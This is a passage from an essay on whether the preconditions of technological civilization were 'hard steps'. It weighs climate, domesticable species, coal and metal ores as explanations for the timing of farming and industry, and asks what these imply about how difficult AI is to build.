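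Whether a planet has land depends largely on how much water it received as it formed, so land is mostly a fixed condition and does not count toward the timing limit.

Plate tectonics may instead have been a delay, since Stern and Gerya think that long-lasting plate movement couldn't begin until the Earth's interior had cooled enough. If complex life had to wait for this until about 800 million years ago, the best estimate of the number of hard steps falls to about one, much as it does if the wait was for oxygen.

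Our ancestors' move onto land was probably not very difficult, since insects, snails and several other groups came ashore separately. It happened at a particular time, so it could in principle have been a hard step. Even if it was, enough time has passed since to leave a substantial chance of another hard step.

The need for fire and metals does not affect the difficulty of AI, but long-range vision is partly relevant because it may have made planning useful enough to justify a larger brain. Engineers can reward planning without reproducing the move from water to land, and the simulated prey planned its escape with a search method like the one in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. However, the prey started with a map and a model of the predator, both of which an animal has to learn.

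Life on land would be stronger evidence that AI is difficult if many lineages had benefited from long sight but hardly any had learned to plan. Reptiles partly fit this pattern because many live on land and see well but show less evidence of planning than birds and mammals. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also require a large brain and the faster neural processing that comes with warm blood. Birds and mammals became warm-blooded separately, and both plan. This suggests that planning wasn't extremely hard to evolve once an animal had long sight and could support a fast enough brain, though crows and dolphins aren't evidence that human-level planning follows easily.

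## Stable climate, domesticable species and the origins of agriculture

Industry almost certainly depends on farming, because miners, smiths and scientists have to eat food that other people produce. *Homo sapiens* had good hands, dry land and natural fires for up to 300,000 years before anyone farmed. Then, in less than 8,000 years, people on several continents began farming independently. Perhaps the climate had been too unstable for farming before then, in which case a stable climate is another non-cognitive precondition of technology.

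### Why farming may have been impossible in the ice age

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) give the best-known version of this idea in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* The Pleistocene was the epoch of repeated ice ages that ended about 11,600 years ago, and the Holocene is the warm period since then. They argue that nobody could have farmed in the last ice age, and that in the Holocene farming was bound to develop and spread in the long run wherever the land suited it.

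Their main evidence is ice from Greenland. Oxygen isotopes in the ice record past temperatures, and dust records how dry the world was. Even in ice 80,000 years old, researchers can make out events that lasted little more than a decade. The climate of the last ice age was dry and very changeable. Warm and cold periods often began and ended abruptly, with spikes of a decade or two in between. Seabed sediments off California show similar swings, of about 8 °C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2 °C in the Holocene.

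Farmers suffer more from such swings than foragers, because a forager can turn to whatever grew well that year. Even in today's climate, bad weather may destroy about 10% of a country's crops, and 10 to 40% in individual Mexican states. Richerson and colleagues suggest that floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Grain stores that last a winter cannot feed a village through several bad years in a row.

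Plants also had less carbon dioxide during the last ice age. Bubbles in Antarctic ice show about 190 parts per million then and about 250 at the start of the Holocene. When carbon dioxide is scarce, leaves develop more pores and lose more water through them, so the shortage made the dryness worse. A model of plant growth suggests that the land held 33% or 60% less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age than in the Holocene, depending on which of two climate models it was run with. Richerson and colleagues can't tell whether dryness, low carbon dioxide or unstable weather mattered most.

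Their hypothesis works only if farming takes longer to develop than the ice-age climate ever stayed settled, but much less than the roughly 30,000 years that fully modern people lived through the ice age. The Holocene record fits these limits. In the Near East, people took about 4,000 years to go from ordinary hunting and gathering to a farming village at Jarmo, in Iraq. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) reports that wheat, barley and rice took 2,000 to 4,000 years to evolve seeds that stay on the stalk until harvest.

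The end of the ice age provides a small test. The Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley during a mild period between about 14,500 and 12,900 years ago. The cold then came back for some 1,300 years, and they returned to a more mobile life. Their successors began to domesticate the same plants once the warmth returned for good. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold spell, so the Natufians' return to mobility suggests that cold or unstable weather was an obstacle in its own right. Some archaeologists think instead that hardship during the cold spell pushed people to first try cultivation. Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar downturns earlier in the ice age led to no farming anywhere.

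The claim that farming was then inevitable relies on competition. Land feeds more people when they farm it, so farmers tend to outnumber and displace their neighbors. Reversals happened in places such as southern Sweden and the Great Basin of North America, but they were rare. California and Australia are harder to explain, because people there never took up farming before Europeans arrived, even though much of California resembles the Near East. Richerson and colleagues point out that people in both places were relying more and more on plants. They may have been on the way to farming, but the claim is only that farming was inevitable "in the long run", which is so vague that 11,000 years without farming doesn't count against it.

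### Where farming began

Larson and colleagues count at least 11 regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently. Other counts run from seven, for only the most widely accepted cases, to 19, the upper limit given in *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance on agriculture*. About a dozen is a fair summary, and *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* uses that number.

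Most of the starts fall into two periods, one between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and the other between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. These are some of the better-dated cases:

| Region | Early evidence | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | Wheat and barley | About 11,500 |
| Mexico | Squash, with maize later | About 10,000 |
| South America | A different squash | About 10,000 |
| North China | Millet farming, already well developed | 8,500 |
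| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder | 6,000 to 4,500 |

South China, the Andes and the part of Africa just south of the Sahara are also on most lists. New Guinea and parts of India are likely additions.

Archaeologists call these starts to farming independent mainly because each region first grew its own plants, with no crops from other regions in the early layers, and seems to have had no farming neighbors at the time. In eastern North America, for example, people grew local plants for about 4,000 years before Mexican maize reached them. Geneticists can add evidence by finding which wild population a crop most resembles.

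The idea of farming could still have spread between regions, since someone who had heard of it could have tried it on local plants. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether a region began farming independently or was inspired by another. Crops also interbreed with wild relatives wherever farmers take them, which can make one domestication look like several. In wet tropical regions, where little plant material survives, the early evidence may be only ditches, as in New Guinea, or starch grains, as in the Amazon.

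It can be hard to tell whether farming began independently in different parts of Africa. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov took the great variety of crops in the highlands of Ethiopia and Eritrea as a sign of independent domestication. According to *The genomics of t’ef and finger millet domestication and spread*, later researchers doubted that variety is a reliable sign, and some think that farming reached the highlands from Egypt, Sudan or Arabia. *Origins and geographic diversification of African rice (Oryza glaberrima)* describes a similar dispute in West Africa, over whether people domesticated rice in one place on the Niger River or gradually in many places. These disputes do not cast doubt on the separate origins of farming in the Near East and the Americas, which had no known contact at the time.

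### How improbable the timing is

Suppose agriculture had ten independent starts, each equally likely to come at any time in the last 300,000 years. The last 11,500 years make up 3.8% of that time, so the chance that all ten would fall in them is 0.038 to the power 10, or about 10<sup>−14</sup>.

Both assumptions are generous. Some of the starts may not have been independent, and people may have been capable of farming only for the last 50,000 years. The table shows what happens if we relax them:

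| Independent starts | Years in which they could have come | Chance that all came in the last 11,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300,000 | 7 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| 7 | 300,000 | 1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 4 | 300,000 | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 10 | 50,000 | 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 4 | 50,000 | 0.3% |

Even the last row is hard to explain by chance, and an observation selection effect doesn't help much. Industry could follow farming within 10,000 years or so, so a civilization may well find that its own ancestors began farming fairly recently. That accounts for one recent start, but the chance that the other nine would all be recent too is still only about 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.

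A better objection is that people may have tried farming many times in the ice age and given up within a few generations, leaving no evidence. But the calculation concerns only farming that lasted and spread, which archaeologists would probably have noticed.

Something must therefore have changed for people on several continents at about the same time. *The Prehistory of Potyviruses*, which dates the spread of a group of plant viruses to the Holocene, draws the same conclusion from nine independent starts of agriculture and attributes the change to climate. The number and timing of the starts don't show that climate was the cause, because they would be the same if the cause had been any other worldwide change.

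### Population, knowledge and other explanations

The human population also grew and spread before farming began. A larger population has more people who might invent something, and it runs short of wild food sooner. According to *Spread of the cycles*, early farming often yielded fewer calories for the effort than foraging, so it would have been worth starting only where people were already crowded. *An earlier revolution* discusses genetic signs that some populations grew before they farmed, though more contact between groups could produce the same signs.

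Richerson and colleagues think population growth is much too fast to explain such a long delay. They assume that a population with plenty of food grows by 1% a year. Starting at 1% of what the land can support, it would reach 99% in about 920 years. Ten thousand people could fill the Old World, at one person per square kilometer, in about 1,400 years. Crowding should therefore have been common throughout the ice age. This is a good argument against the idea that people took tens of thousands of years to run out of room. It's weaker against the idea that inventions depend on the number of people, because the number the land could support may have risen slowly as tools improved.

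The time needed to accumulate knowledge does not explain the delay very well. People in the Near East and Mexico, who had no contact with each other, would have had to learn about different plants and be ready to farm at nearly the same time. People probably reached the Americas less than 25,000 years ago, yet some were growing squash there by 10,000 years ago. If learning about local plants had been the main obstacle, we would expect the Old World to have had a much longer lead.

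These explanations are hard to separate from climate, since a better climate feeds more people. *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions* reports that people there settled and began to grow plants when food was plentiful. That fits a climate that had become favorable better than it fits a growing population short of food, but the evidence comes from only one region.

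*Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, which accepts the climate hypothesis, cites evidence that early farmers in the Near East multiplied no faster than hunter-gatherers in western North America until well into the Holocene. Farming's competitive advantage must have been small for thousands of years, so it was less likely to make farming inevitable quickly.

### The previous warm period

The climate hypothesis is harder to reconcile with the lack of farming about 125,000 years ago, when the world was last as warm as it has been in the Holocene. *Homo sapiens* already existed, but nobody is known to have farmed. An article in The Conversation cites two earlier warm periods as well, about 200,000 and 325,000 years ago, and concludes that climate can't have been the only cause. It also expresses doubt that farming was impossible everywhere during the ice age.

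This rough calculation again uses illustrative assumptions. Ten starts of agriculture in 11,500 years is one every 1,150 years. At that rate, we would expect 8.7 starts in an earlier warm period of 10,000 years, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 6,000. So either the climate then was less suitable than it is now, or the people were different in some way that matters.

Richerson and colleagues think it very likely that humans of that time, despite their modern bodies, did not yet behave like modern people and were neither mentally nor culturally able to develop farming. This would rescue the hypothesis but make it less useful as evidence about AI, because a cognitive step may also have been needed. The article in The Conversation argues instead that all living human populations have similar intelligence, so their common ancestors probably had it before those populations began to separate,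 around 300,000 years ago.

A smaller population might be enough to explain the lack of farming, without any change in the brain. If the rate of new starts is proportional to population, and only a tenth as many people were alive, the expected number of starts falls to 0.87 and the chance of none rises to 42%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but most Homo sapiens still lived in Africa then, and none lived in the Americas or Australia.

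The climate of earlier warm periods may also have been less stable than it looks. In Antarctic ice, each of the four warm periods before the Holocene appears as a short, sharp peak rather than a long plateau. One Greenland core suggests the most recent of these was more variable than the Holocene, but ice that old may have been disturbed, and a core from nearby doesn't match. Other records show a stable climate from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, which is nearly as long as the Holocene has lasted. Carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years, so it was not an obstacle to farming. Unless the climate was much less stable than these records suggest, a warm and fairly stable period was not sufficient for farming.

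### Seasonality and storage

The economist Andrea Matranga also doubts that warmth and stability are enough to explain the origins of farming. Areas near the Equator had been warm for tens of thousands of years, and nobody farmed there. (Richerson and colleagues could reply that rainfall in the tropics was erratic in the ice age and that carbon dioxide was low everywhere.) Matranga proposes in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) that the important change was a greater difference between the seasons. After the peak of the ice age, slow changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit strengthened the northern seasons, and by 12,000 years ago they were stronger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Food was plentiful in one season and scarce in the other, so people had a reason to store it. Stored food is hard to carry, so they settled down, and settled people who handle seeds all year are well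 placed to discover farming.

His model has a band of foragers, two places and two months. A hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. A valley has nothing in July but 1 − σ + γ in December. Nomads move between the two places and eat 1 + σ and then 1 − σ + γ. Settlers stay on the hill, store the summer surplus and eat one unit in each month. Bands dislike hunger more than they like feasts, so they compare the products of the two months' meals, and settling is better when:

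(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

If γ is 0.2, a band should settle once σ exceeds about 0.56. At σ = 0.8, nomads would eat 1.8 units of food in one season and 0.4 in the other. If they settled, they would give up about 9% of their yearly food but never go short. This could explain why early farmers were shorter than their foraging ancestors but show fewer signs of interrupted growth in childhood. In the central Ohio Valley, foragers' bones had on average 11 lines left by such interruptions. The farmers who followed them had four on average and were about three centimeters shorter.

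To test the idea worldwide, Matranga used a computer reconstruction of the climate of the last 22,000 years and divided the land into large squares. People adopted farming earlier in squares with a wider gap between summer and winter temperatures. An extra 8 °C was associated with adoption about 1,500 years earlier in his preferred analysis, though he also gives a figure of 1,000 years. In the model, the odds of independent invention in any 500-year period were 1 to 2,600 at an average gap of 12 °C and 1 to 700 at 20 °C.

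Those odds rest on only seven inventions. Seasonal rainfall had no statistically significant effect on invention, although Matranga's explanation of the starts in the tropics depends on it. The archaeological sequences are also mixed. They matched 22 of his 28 predictions, four for each of the seven regions, such as that people stored food before they farmed. In Mexico, some farming came before both settled life and storage. His results for Europe are firmer because they use 750 excavated sites, but they concern how fast farming spread there from the Near East, not how it began.

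The previous warm period is also a problem for Matranga's explanation. His climate data don't go back that far, but the Earth's orbit probably made northern seasons even stronger then than in the early Holocene. Strong seasons may well have determined where farming began first, but they don't explain on their own why it had not begun 110,000 years earlier.

### Domesticable plants and animals

Farming also requires species that people can domesticate. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that these are rare and unevenly spread, and that this gave Eurasia its early lead. He counted 148 species of wild herbivorous or omnivorous land mammals weighing over 45 kilograms, of which people had domesticated only 14 before the twentieth century.

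| Region | Candidate species | Domesticated |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasia | 72 | 13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 51 | 0 |
| The Americas | 24 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 |

For plants, Diamond relied on the geographer Mark Blumler's list of the 56 wild grasses with the heaviest seeds. Of these, 32 grow in the Mediterranean climate zone of western Eurasia, the home of wheat and barley.

The difference between Eurasia and Africa is not chance. If each African species had had the Eurasian success rate of 13 in 72, the chance of none being domesticated would have been about 1 in 25,000. But the counts don't show whether the African animals were unsuitable or people had less reason to domesticate them. Once cattle, sheep and goats had reached Africa, for instance, a herder had little to gain from starting again with buffalo. Diamond answers that modern attempts with animals such as the zebra have failed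 too, which is fair evidence that zebras, at least, were unsuitable. Larson and colleagues still list as an open problem why people domesticated so few of the species they hunted and gathered.

Matranga also added a measure of domesticable plants to his worldwide analysis. The measure helped predict when a region began to farm, but adding it barely changed the estimated effect of seasonality. Diamond's explanation therefore seems partly right about timing, but incomplete.

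Farming could begin without especially good species. People in eastern North America started with goosefoot and marsh elder, which few people today would recognize as crops. Pre-Columbian Mexico had cities but no large domestic animals to pull plows or carts. Many useful traits, such as larger fruit in tomatoes, also exist as variants in the wild plants, so farmers didn't have to wait for new mutations. Good species probably made farming faster and more productive, but a planet with animals and flowering plants as varied as ours would probably have some that were suitable.

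### Whether farming was a hard step

Technology may not require farming at every stage. The Jomon people of Japan lived in settled villages and made huge quantities of pottery by 11,000 years ago, thousands of years before they grew any crops. But nobody has shown that wild food could support mines, foundries and universities, so they probably require some form of farming.

Agriculture was not a hard step for humans in the Holocene, since it began independently about once every thousand years. This holds whether the trigger was climate, population or storage, and whether agriculture started seven times or 19. The conclusion applies only to humans, though, because all the inventors belonged to one species.

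Farming doesn't seem to have needed a new kind of mind either. Some ants and termites grow fungus for food. Cereals probably came to keep their seeds on the stalk by accident, because people harvesting with sickles took home and sowed the seeds that had stayed on. People had to notice that sown seeds grow and to plan for a harvest months away, but foragers know a great deal about plants and already planned ahead. If early *Homo sapiens* did lack some ability that farming required, it must have appeared before the ice age ended.

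We can't infer from the repeated origins of farming on Earth whether climates like the Holocene's are rare on other planets. On Earth, warm periods have come roughly every 100,000 years for the last million years, so a clever species would not have to wait long for one. The ice ages themselves are unusual. According to Richerson and colleagues, the climate has been getting colder and more variable for 14 million years, so a species ready to farm before then might not have had to wait at all. Other planets could have climates that are steadier than ours or much more variable, and astronomers can't yet observe their weather from decade to decade.

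If stable climates were extremely rare, that would be a fixed condition that helped explain a shortage of civilizations without making AI any harder to build. A stable climate could even hinder the evolution of intelligence, because an unstable one may reward animals that learn quickly. A planet whose climate was always stable might therefore have good farmland but no animals intelligent enough to farm it. In that case, agriculture would require a rarer kind of climate, one that stayed unstable long enough for intelligence to evolve and then became stable. Engineers can reward quick learning in AI by repeatedly changing the tasks.

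## Fossil fuels and metal ores

Farming can feed miners and engineers, but industry also needs fuel and metal ores. People had farmed for more than 10,000 years before Britain industrialized in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using coal as its main fuel. If industry depends on coal and rich ores near the surface, and few planets have them, this could help explain why technological civilizations are rare.

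### An economy limited by plant growth

Before coal, nearly all the energy people used came from recently grown plants. Wood provided heat, while crops and pasture fed the people and animals that did the work. The historian Tony Wrigley called this "the organic economy" (Campop 2024). Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, so land limited how much energy people had. Growing more wood meant growing less food or wool. Adam Smith and David Ricardo therefore expected economic growth to stop eventually.

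*Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2010) argues that coal removed this limit because it stores millions of years of plant growth. By Wrigley's figures, which he summarized for VoxEU, people and draught animals supplied 55% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, and coal supplied 11%. By the 1850s coal supplied 92%, and people burned over 240 times as much of it as in the 1560s.

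For a long time, this growth had little to do with machines. Coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century, mainly as a source of heat, according to Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*. Coal was harder to use for making iron because its impurities spoiled the metal, and ironmakers needed decades of trial and error to replace charcoal with it. The steam engine then turned heat into motion, so coal could also do the work of muscles.

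### The woodland needed to replace coal

In the 1850s, coal supplied England and Wales with about 1.69 million terajoules a year. At 29 gigajoules per tonne, that is 58 million tonnes.

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell estimated that wood from a hectare of coppice, woodland that people cut every 5 to 15 years and that regrows from the stumps, could replace the energy from 5 to 10 tonnes of coal each year. His estimate comes from a 2015 essay for Aeon, part of which appears in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016). Energy Skeptic's *From wood to fossil fueled civilizations* gives a much lower yield, equivalent to about 1.25 tonnes.

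Dividing 58 million tonnes by Dartnell's yields gives 5.8 to 11.6 million hectares of woodland. England and Wales cover 15.1 million hectares. At the lower yield, they would have needed about 47 million hectares, three times the area of the whole country. The same calculation for earlier decades gives these results:

| Decade | Coal, million tonnes a year | Share of land needed at Dartnell's yields | Share needed at the lower yield |
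|---|---|---|---|
| 1700s | 2.9 | 2–4% | 15% |
| 1750s | 4.9 | 3–6% | 26% |
| 1800s | 14 | 9–19% | 75% |
| 1850s | 58 | 39–77% | 309% |

The country could have managed without coal in 1700, though perhaps not comfortably, but by the 1850s replacing coal with wood would have taken a large part of its farmland, even at the best yields. Wrigley claims that making iron with charcoal at the mid-nineteenth-century scale would have required covering all of Britain with trees. This would be true only if yields were much lower than Dartnell's.

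### Why Britain was first

Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) explains why coal mattered more in Britain than elsewhere. Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century. But China's main coal deposits were in the north-west, far from the workshops of the Yangtze delta, while British coal was close to towns, skilled craftsmen and water transport. British mines also tended to flood, which created a demand for pumps. Pomeranz also gave the American colonies a large role, because they supplied Britain with cotton and other products that would otherwise have taken up land at home.

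Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable in Britain to invent machines that used fuel to save labor. The first steam engines wasted so much coal that they were economical mainly at mines, where coal cost almost nothing. Engineers improved them there until they were worth using elsewhere. Other historians have since questioned whether British wages were as high as Allen thought.

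If Pomeranz or Allen is right, a planet could have plenty of coal and still lack it where an industrial revolution might start. But the coal doesn't have to stay easy to reach. Miners around Newcastle had largely exhausted the shallow seams by the 1740s, and British coal output kept growing because they learned to dig deeper.

Coal alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution. Luisa Rodriguez, in a rough draft on recovery from the collapse of civilization, describes two societies that some historians think came close to industrializing. The Roman Empire had extensive trade, property rights and growing coal production. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960 to 1127) had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and enormous growth in iron output. Neither industrialized. Some historians therefore think the missing factor may have been institutions that reward investment,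 or the scientific culture that the economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasizes.

This dispute is mostly about why industry began in Britain in the eighteenth century. For estimating how rare civilizations are, the only relevant question here is whether some society on a planet would have industrialized eventually. A shortage of good institutions in one century is weak evidence about that, because people can fix it later, unlike a shortage of coal.

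### How coal formed

Coal begins as peat, a mass of dead plants that builds up in a swamp faster than it rots. Water slows the rotting by keeping oxygen out. If the ground sinks, sediment buries the peat, and heat and pressure turn it into coal over millions of years. An exceptional amount of coal, including most of what powered British industry, dates from the Carboniferous, about 360 to 300 million years ago.

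A popular explanation is that coal accumulated because forests appeared some 60 million years before fungi could properly digest wood. Lignin, a polymer that stiffens plants' cell walls, is very hard to break down, and white rot fungi are best known for doing it. *The Paleozoic origin of enzymatic mechanisms for lignin degradation* compared the genomes of 31 fungi to estimate when this ability evolved. The estimated date may coincide with a sharp drop in carbon burial around the end of the Carboniferous.

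*Delayed fungal evolution did not cause the Paleozoic peak in coal production* (Nelsen, DiMichele and colleagues, 2016) rejected this explanation. Many Carboniferous coal beds consist mainly of the bark of lycopsids, an extinct group of tree-sized plants, and this bark contained little lignin. When plants with more lignin replaced them, coal built up at about the same rate. Some other fungi and bacteria can alter lignin, using different enzymes. Signs of decay appear throughout the fossil record, including wood rotted by fungi in coal from before the Carboniferous.

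Nelsen and colleagues attribute the peak to climate and geology. The continents were merging into the supercontinent Pangaea, which pushed up mountains and made deep basins beside them. Many of these basins were in the wet tropics, so they filled with plants as they sank. Kevin Boyce, one of the researchers, told Stanford News that the tropics are still wet today but have no such basin to fill.

The timing also counts against the fungal explanation. *Contemporaneous radiations of fungi and plants linked to symbiosis* dates the start of the swamps' decline to between 312 and 306 million years ago, slightly before the main group of lignin-digesting fungi diversified. These fungi aren't known to rot wood under water, so they would have had little effect on a flooded swamp. But the same paper describes the coal plants as rich in lignin, which conflicts with Nelsen and colleagues' account. The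 fungus researcher David Hibbett told Scientific American that slow decay and burial in swamps were "not mutually exclusive" explanations.

If coal formed only because wood evolved long before organisms that could digest it, coal might be rare on other planets, because on most of them such organisms might evolve soon after wood. If coal requires only swamp plants and sinking ground, most planets with forests and active geology should have some.

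Coal from other periods supports the second view. Coal has been forming from plants for about 410 million years. *Quantifying climate conditions for the formation of coals and evaporites* finds that most deposits formed near the equator until 250 million years ago and at middle and high latitudes afterwards. The world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, extracts coal that is only about 60 million years old. A planet that never had anything like the Carboniferous could therefore have a lot of coal, though not necessarily of the same quality or in convenient places.

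Plate tectonics played a large part in forming Earth's deep basins. If moving plates are as rare as Stern and Gerya think, coal may be rare too. But their estimate already excludes planets without moving plates, so we shouldn't count the rarity of plate tectonics again when we account for coal.

Oil matters less than coal because the modern oil industry began only around 1859, when Britain had already industrialized. Oil forms mainly from plankton buried under the seabed. For both fuels, the total amount in the crust matters less than the amount people can easily extract. *What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015) argues that only a small fraction of the crust's fossil carbon yields more energy than it takes to extract, and an even smaller fraction yields enough to build an industrial civilization.

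### How ores become concentrated

Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, copper about 0.006%, and tin about 0.0002%. Ordinary rock is therefore useless as a source of copper or tin. A rock that is 1% tin has about 5,000 times the crust's average concentration.

Hot water concentrates many metals. It circulates through cracks around a body of magma, dissolves metal from a large volume of rock, and deposits it in a much smaller volume as the water cools. Magma can also concentrate metals, because some of them stay in the liquid while the rest of the magma crystallizes. Rivers concentrate ore further by washing away light sand and leaving the heavy grains behind. Early miners found much of their tin in these river deposits.

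The largest iron deposits formed in the sea. The early oceans contained a lot of dissolved iron and almost no oxygen. When photosynthesis began to release oxygen, the oxygen turned the iron into minerals like rust, which sank and built up in layers known as banded iron formations. Most of them are between about 2.8 and 1.8 billion years old. Oxygen may not have been essential, since some bacteria can turn dissolved iron into these minerals without it. Early smelters didn't need these deposits. Many used bog iron, which forms in wetlands where iron-rich groundwater meets the air.

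Tin is scarce enough to have caused supply problems. Bronze is typically about a tenth tin, and the Bronze Age cities of the eastern Mediterranean had to bring much of theirs from far away. A ship that sank around 1300 BC off Uluburun, in modern Turkey, carried about ten tonnes of copper and one tonne of tin. But a planet without tin could still have metalworkers. Some early smiths hardened copper with arsenic instead, and much of Africa south of the Sahara adopted iron without a bronze age first.

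Most rocky planets with water and volcanoes should have some ores, since ordinary geological processes concentrate them. It is much harder to estimate how many have ores that a society with hand tools could find and dig up, and astronomers have no way to check.

### Industry without fossil fuels

No Tech Magazine's *Can We Reboot Civilisation Without Fossil Fuels?* (2015) quotes Dartnell asking what would have happened if the Earth had never acquired its coal and oil. According to the Long Now Foundation, he answers that an industrial civilization might be possible without them, but "it would be extremely difficult". The greatest difficulty is producing the heat to make metal, glass and cement.

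Charcoal can replace coal in a blast furnace. As late as 1840, nearly all American iron came from charcoal furnaces. Brazil, an example Dartnell uses (Lall 2015), still makes several million tonnes of iron a year with charcoal, much of it from eucalyptus plantations. This exceeds Britain's iron output in the mid-1850s, though Brazil has far more land and modern forestry. In the nineteenth century, engineers in France and Austria tried to build an iron and steel industry that ran on wood. La Vie des idées attributes their failure to cheaper transport and freer trade, which let coal-fired works undercut them. They would not have faced this competition on a planet without coal.

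Early factories could also run without steam. Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford ran on water power from 1771, and many others followed. Water supplied only 0.1% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1850s, but spinning cotton takes far less energy than smelting iron. By the late nineteenth century, waterwheels and windmills could also generate electricity, and lead-acid batteries powered some of the first cars, according to Advanced Science News. Norwegian factories began to make nitrogen fertilizer with hydroelectric power in 1905. These machines can run without fossil fuels, but their inventors all lived in a world that already had cheap coal and steel.

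Electricity is also an awkward way to produce very high temperatures. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* explains that fuel burns up as it produces heat, while an electric heater has to survive the heat it produces. Early engineers would have found it much easier to burn wood.

Wood gas worked well enough in an emergency during the Second World War, when hundreds of thousands of European cars and trucks ran on gas from wood or charcoal. Alcohol made from plants is another option, but Rodriguez notes that keeping even one car running on it would take an immense amount of land.

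Dartnell suggests that the most promising places would be parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have fast rivers and large forests. Sweden has about 28 million hectares of forest today. Even at the lower yield, about 11 million hectares would supply as much energy each year as the coal that England and Wales burned annually between 1800 and 1809. The forests could therefore have supported an early industrial economy, if people could afford to transport all that wood. Matching coal use in the 1850s would take more forest than Sweden has. Industry without coal would probably have stayed smaller for much longer, but its engineers would have had a strong reason to develop hydroelectric power.

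### Recovery after a collapse

Researchers who study whether civilization could recover from a catastrophe also ask whether enough fossil fuel is left, since people have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. Rodriguez thinks enough remains for at least one more industrial revolution. In 2018, the North Antelope Rochelle mine alone produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as Britain did in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could dig there without very advanced technology. Rodriguez warns that repeated collapses could eventually use up what is left.

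The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed buying coal mines to keep the coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?* concludes that this would be expensive and often illegal. A commenter on the post guesses that there is a 5% chance that industry never returns after a collapse, and that doubling the remaining fossil fuels would remove only a twentieth of this risk. If these guesses are right, fuel is a fairly small part of the problem.

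*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates technology and resources over the next thousand years, running each of several scenarios 200 times. In one scenario, civilization collapses nearly ten times per run on average. Civilization must recover before it can collapse again, so the model already assumes that resources allow repeated recoveries.

Survivors of a collapse would have less accessible fuel than people did in 1700, but unlike a species that never had coal, they would also have books and vast amounts of scrap metal. Even a quick recovery would therefore be only weak evidence that industry could develop without coal in the first place.

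### Fuels, ores and the difficulty of AI

Metal is almost certainly necessary for technology, but an industrial revolution can start without tin or oil, and probably without coal, though coal made industrialization much faster and easier. Coal and ores have formed in many places over hundreds of millions of years, so they don't seem extremely rare among planets with forests, water and active geology. The supply of accessible deposits is largely fixed by the time a species learns to mine.

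Industry arose independently only once, but Rodriguez points out that we should expect this because the world was already so connected. If some society would have industrialized on its own every thousand years on average, and industry took a century to spread to every place likely to industrialize, the chance of a second independent start would be only about 10%.

Rodriguez's best guess is that industry takes 10,000 years on average to develop after farming, and her pessimistic estimate is 90,000. Either would be far too short for a hard step. The actual date of industrialization supports her. If a farming species had a million years in which to industrialize, and industrialization was an extremely improbable event that could come at any time, only about 1% of the rare species that succeeded would do so within the first 11,000 years, as we did. So industry probably didn't require a very long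 random wait once people were farming, but it may still have required a planet with unusually good coal.

A shortage of coal or ores could reduce the number of civilizations that build computers, but it wouldn't make AI harder for those that do, since they already have metal and electricity.

The explanation that emphasizes science is a partial exception, because the scientific method is a better way of thinking and so would count as a cognitive step in this classification. AI engineers already use it, so it wouldn't be much of an obstacle for them. An AI that does research would have to learn it, but that doesn't seem to require a new kind of mind, since people learned it without any change in their brains.

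## The long delay between modern humans and civilization

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and spent about 96% of that time without farms and about 99.9% of it without industry. Coal and ores were in the ground the whole time, and people already had hands, fire and dry land. An unstable climate may explain why nobody farmed in the last ice age, but not why nobody farmed in the warm period before it. If early humans lacked a mental ability that farming or industry required, there may have been a cognitive step within the history of our own species. Otherwise, those 300,000 years are our clearest example of human-level minds without technology.

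| Years ago | Development |
|---|---|
| About 300,000 | Oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco |
| About 70,000 | Pierced shells and engraved ochre at Blombos Cave in South Africa |
| 60,000–50,000 | Main dispersal out of Africa |
| About 35,000 | Cave art in Europe |
| About 11,500 | Farming in the Near East |
| About 6,000 | First cities in Mesopotamia, with writing soon after |
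| About 250 | Industry in Britain |

### The sapient paradox

In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), the archaeologist Colin Renfrew asked why villages, towns and cities are only about 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago. He called this puzzle the sapient paradox.

Renfrew (2006), in *Becoming Human*, divided our past into two phases. In the speciation phase, genes and culture changed together until our species took its present form. In the "tectonic" phase, named after the Greek word for carpenter, people changed their way of life while their genes stayed much the same. He thought that a child born today would differ very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago. One of his reasons was that all living populations have language, although their ancestors went separate ways after leaving Africa, so the capacity for it probably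 existed before they left.

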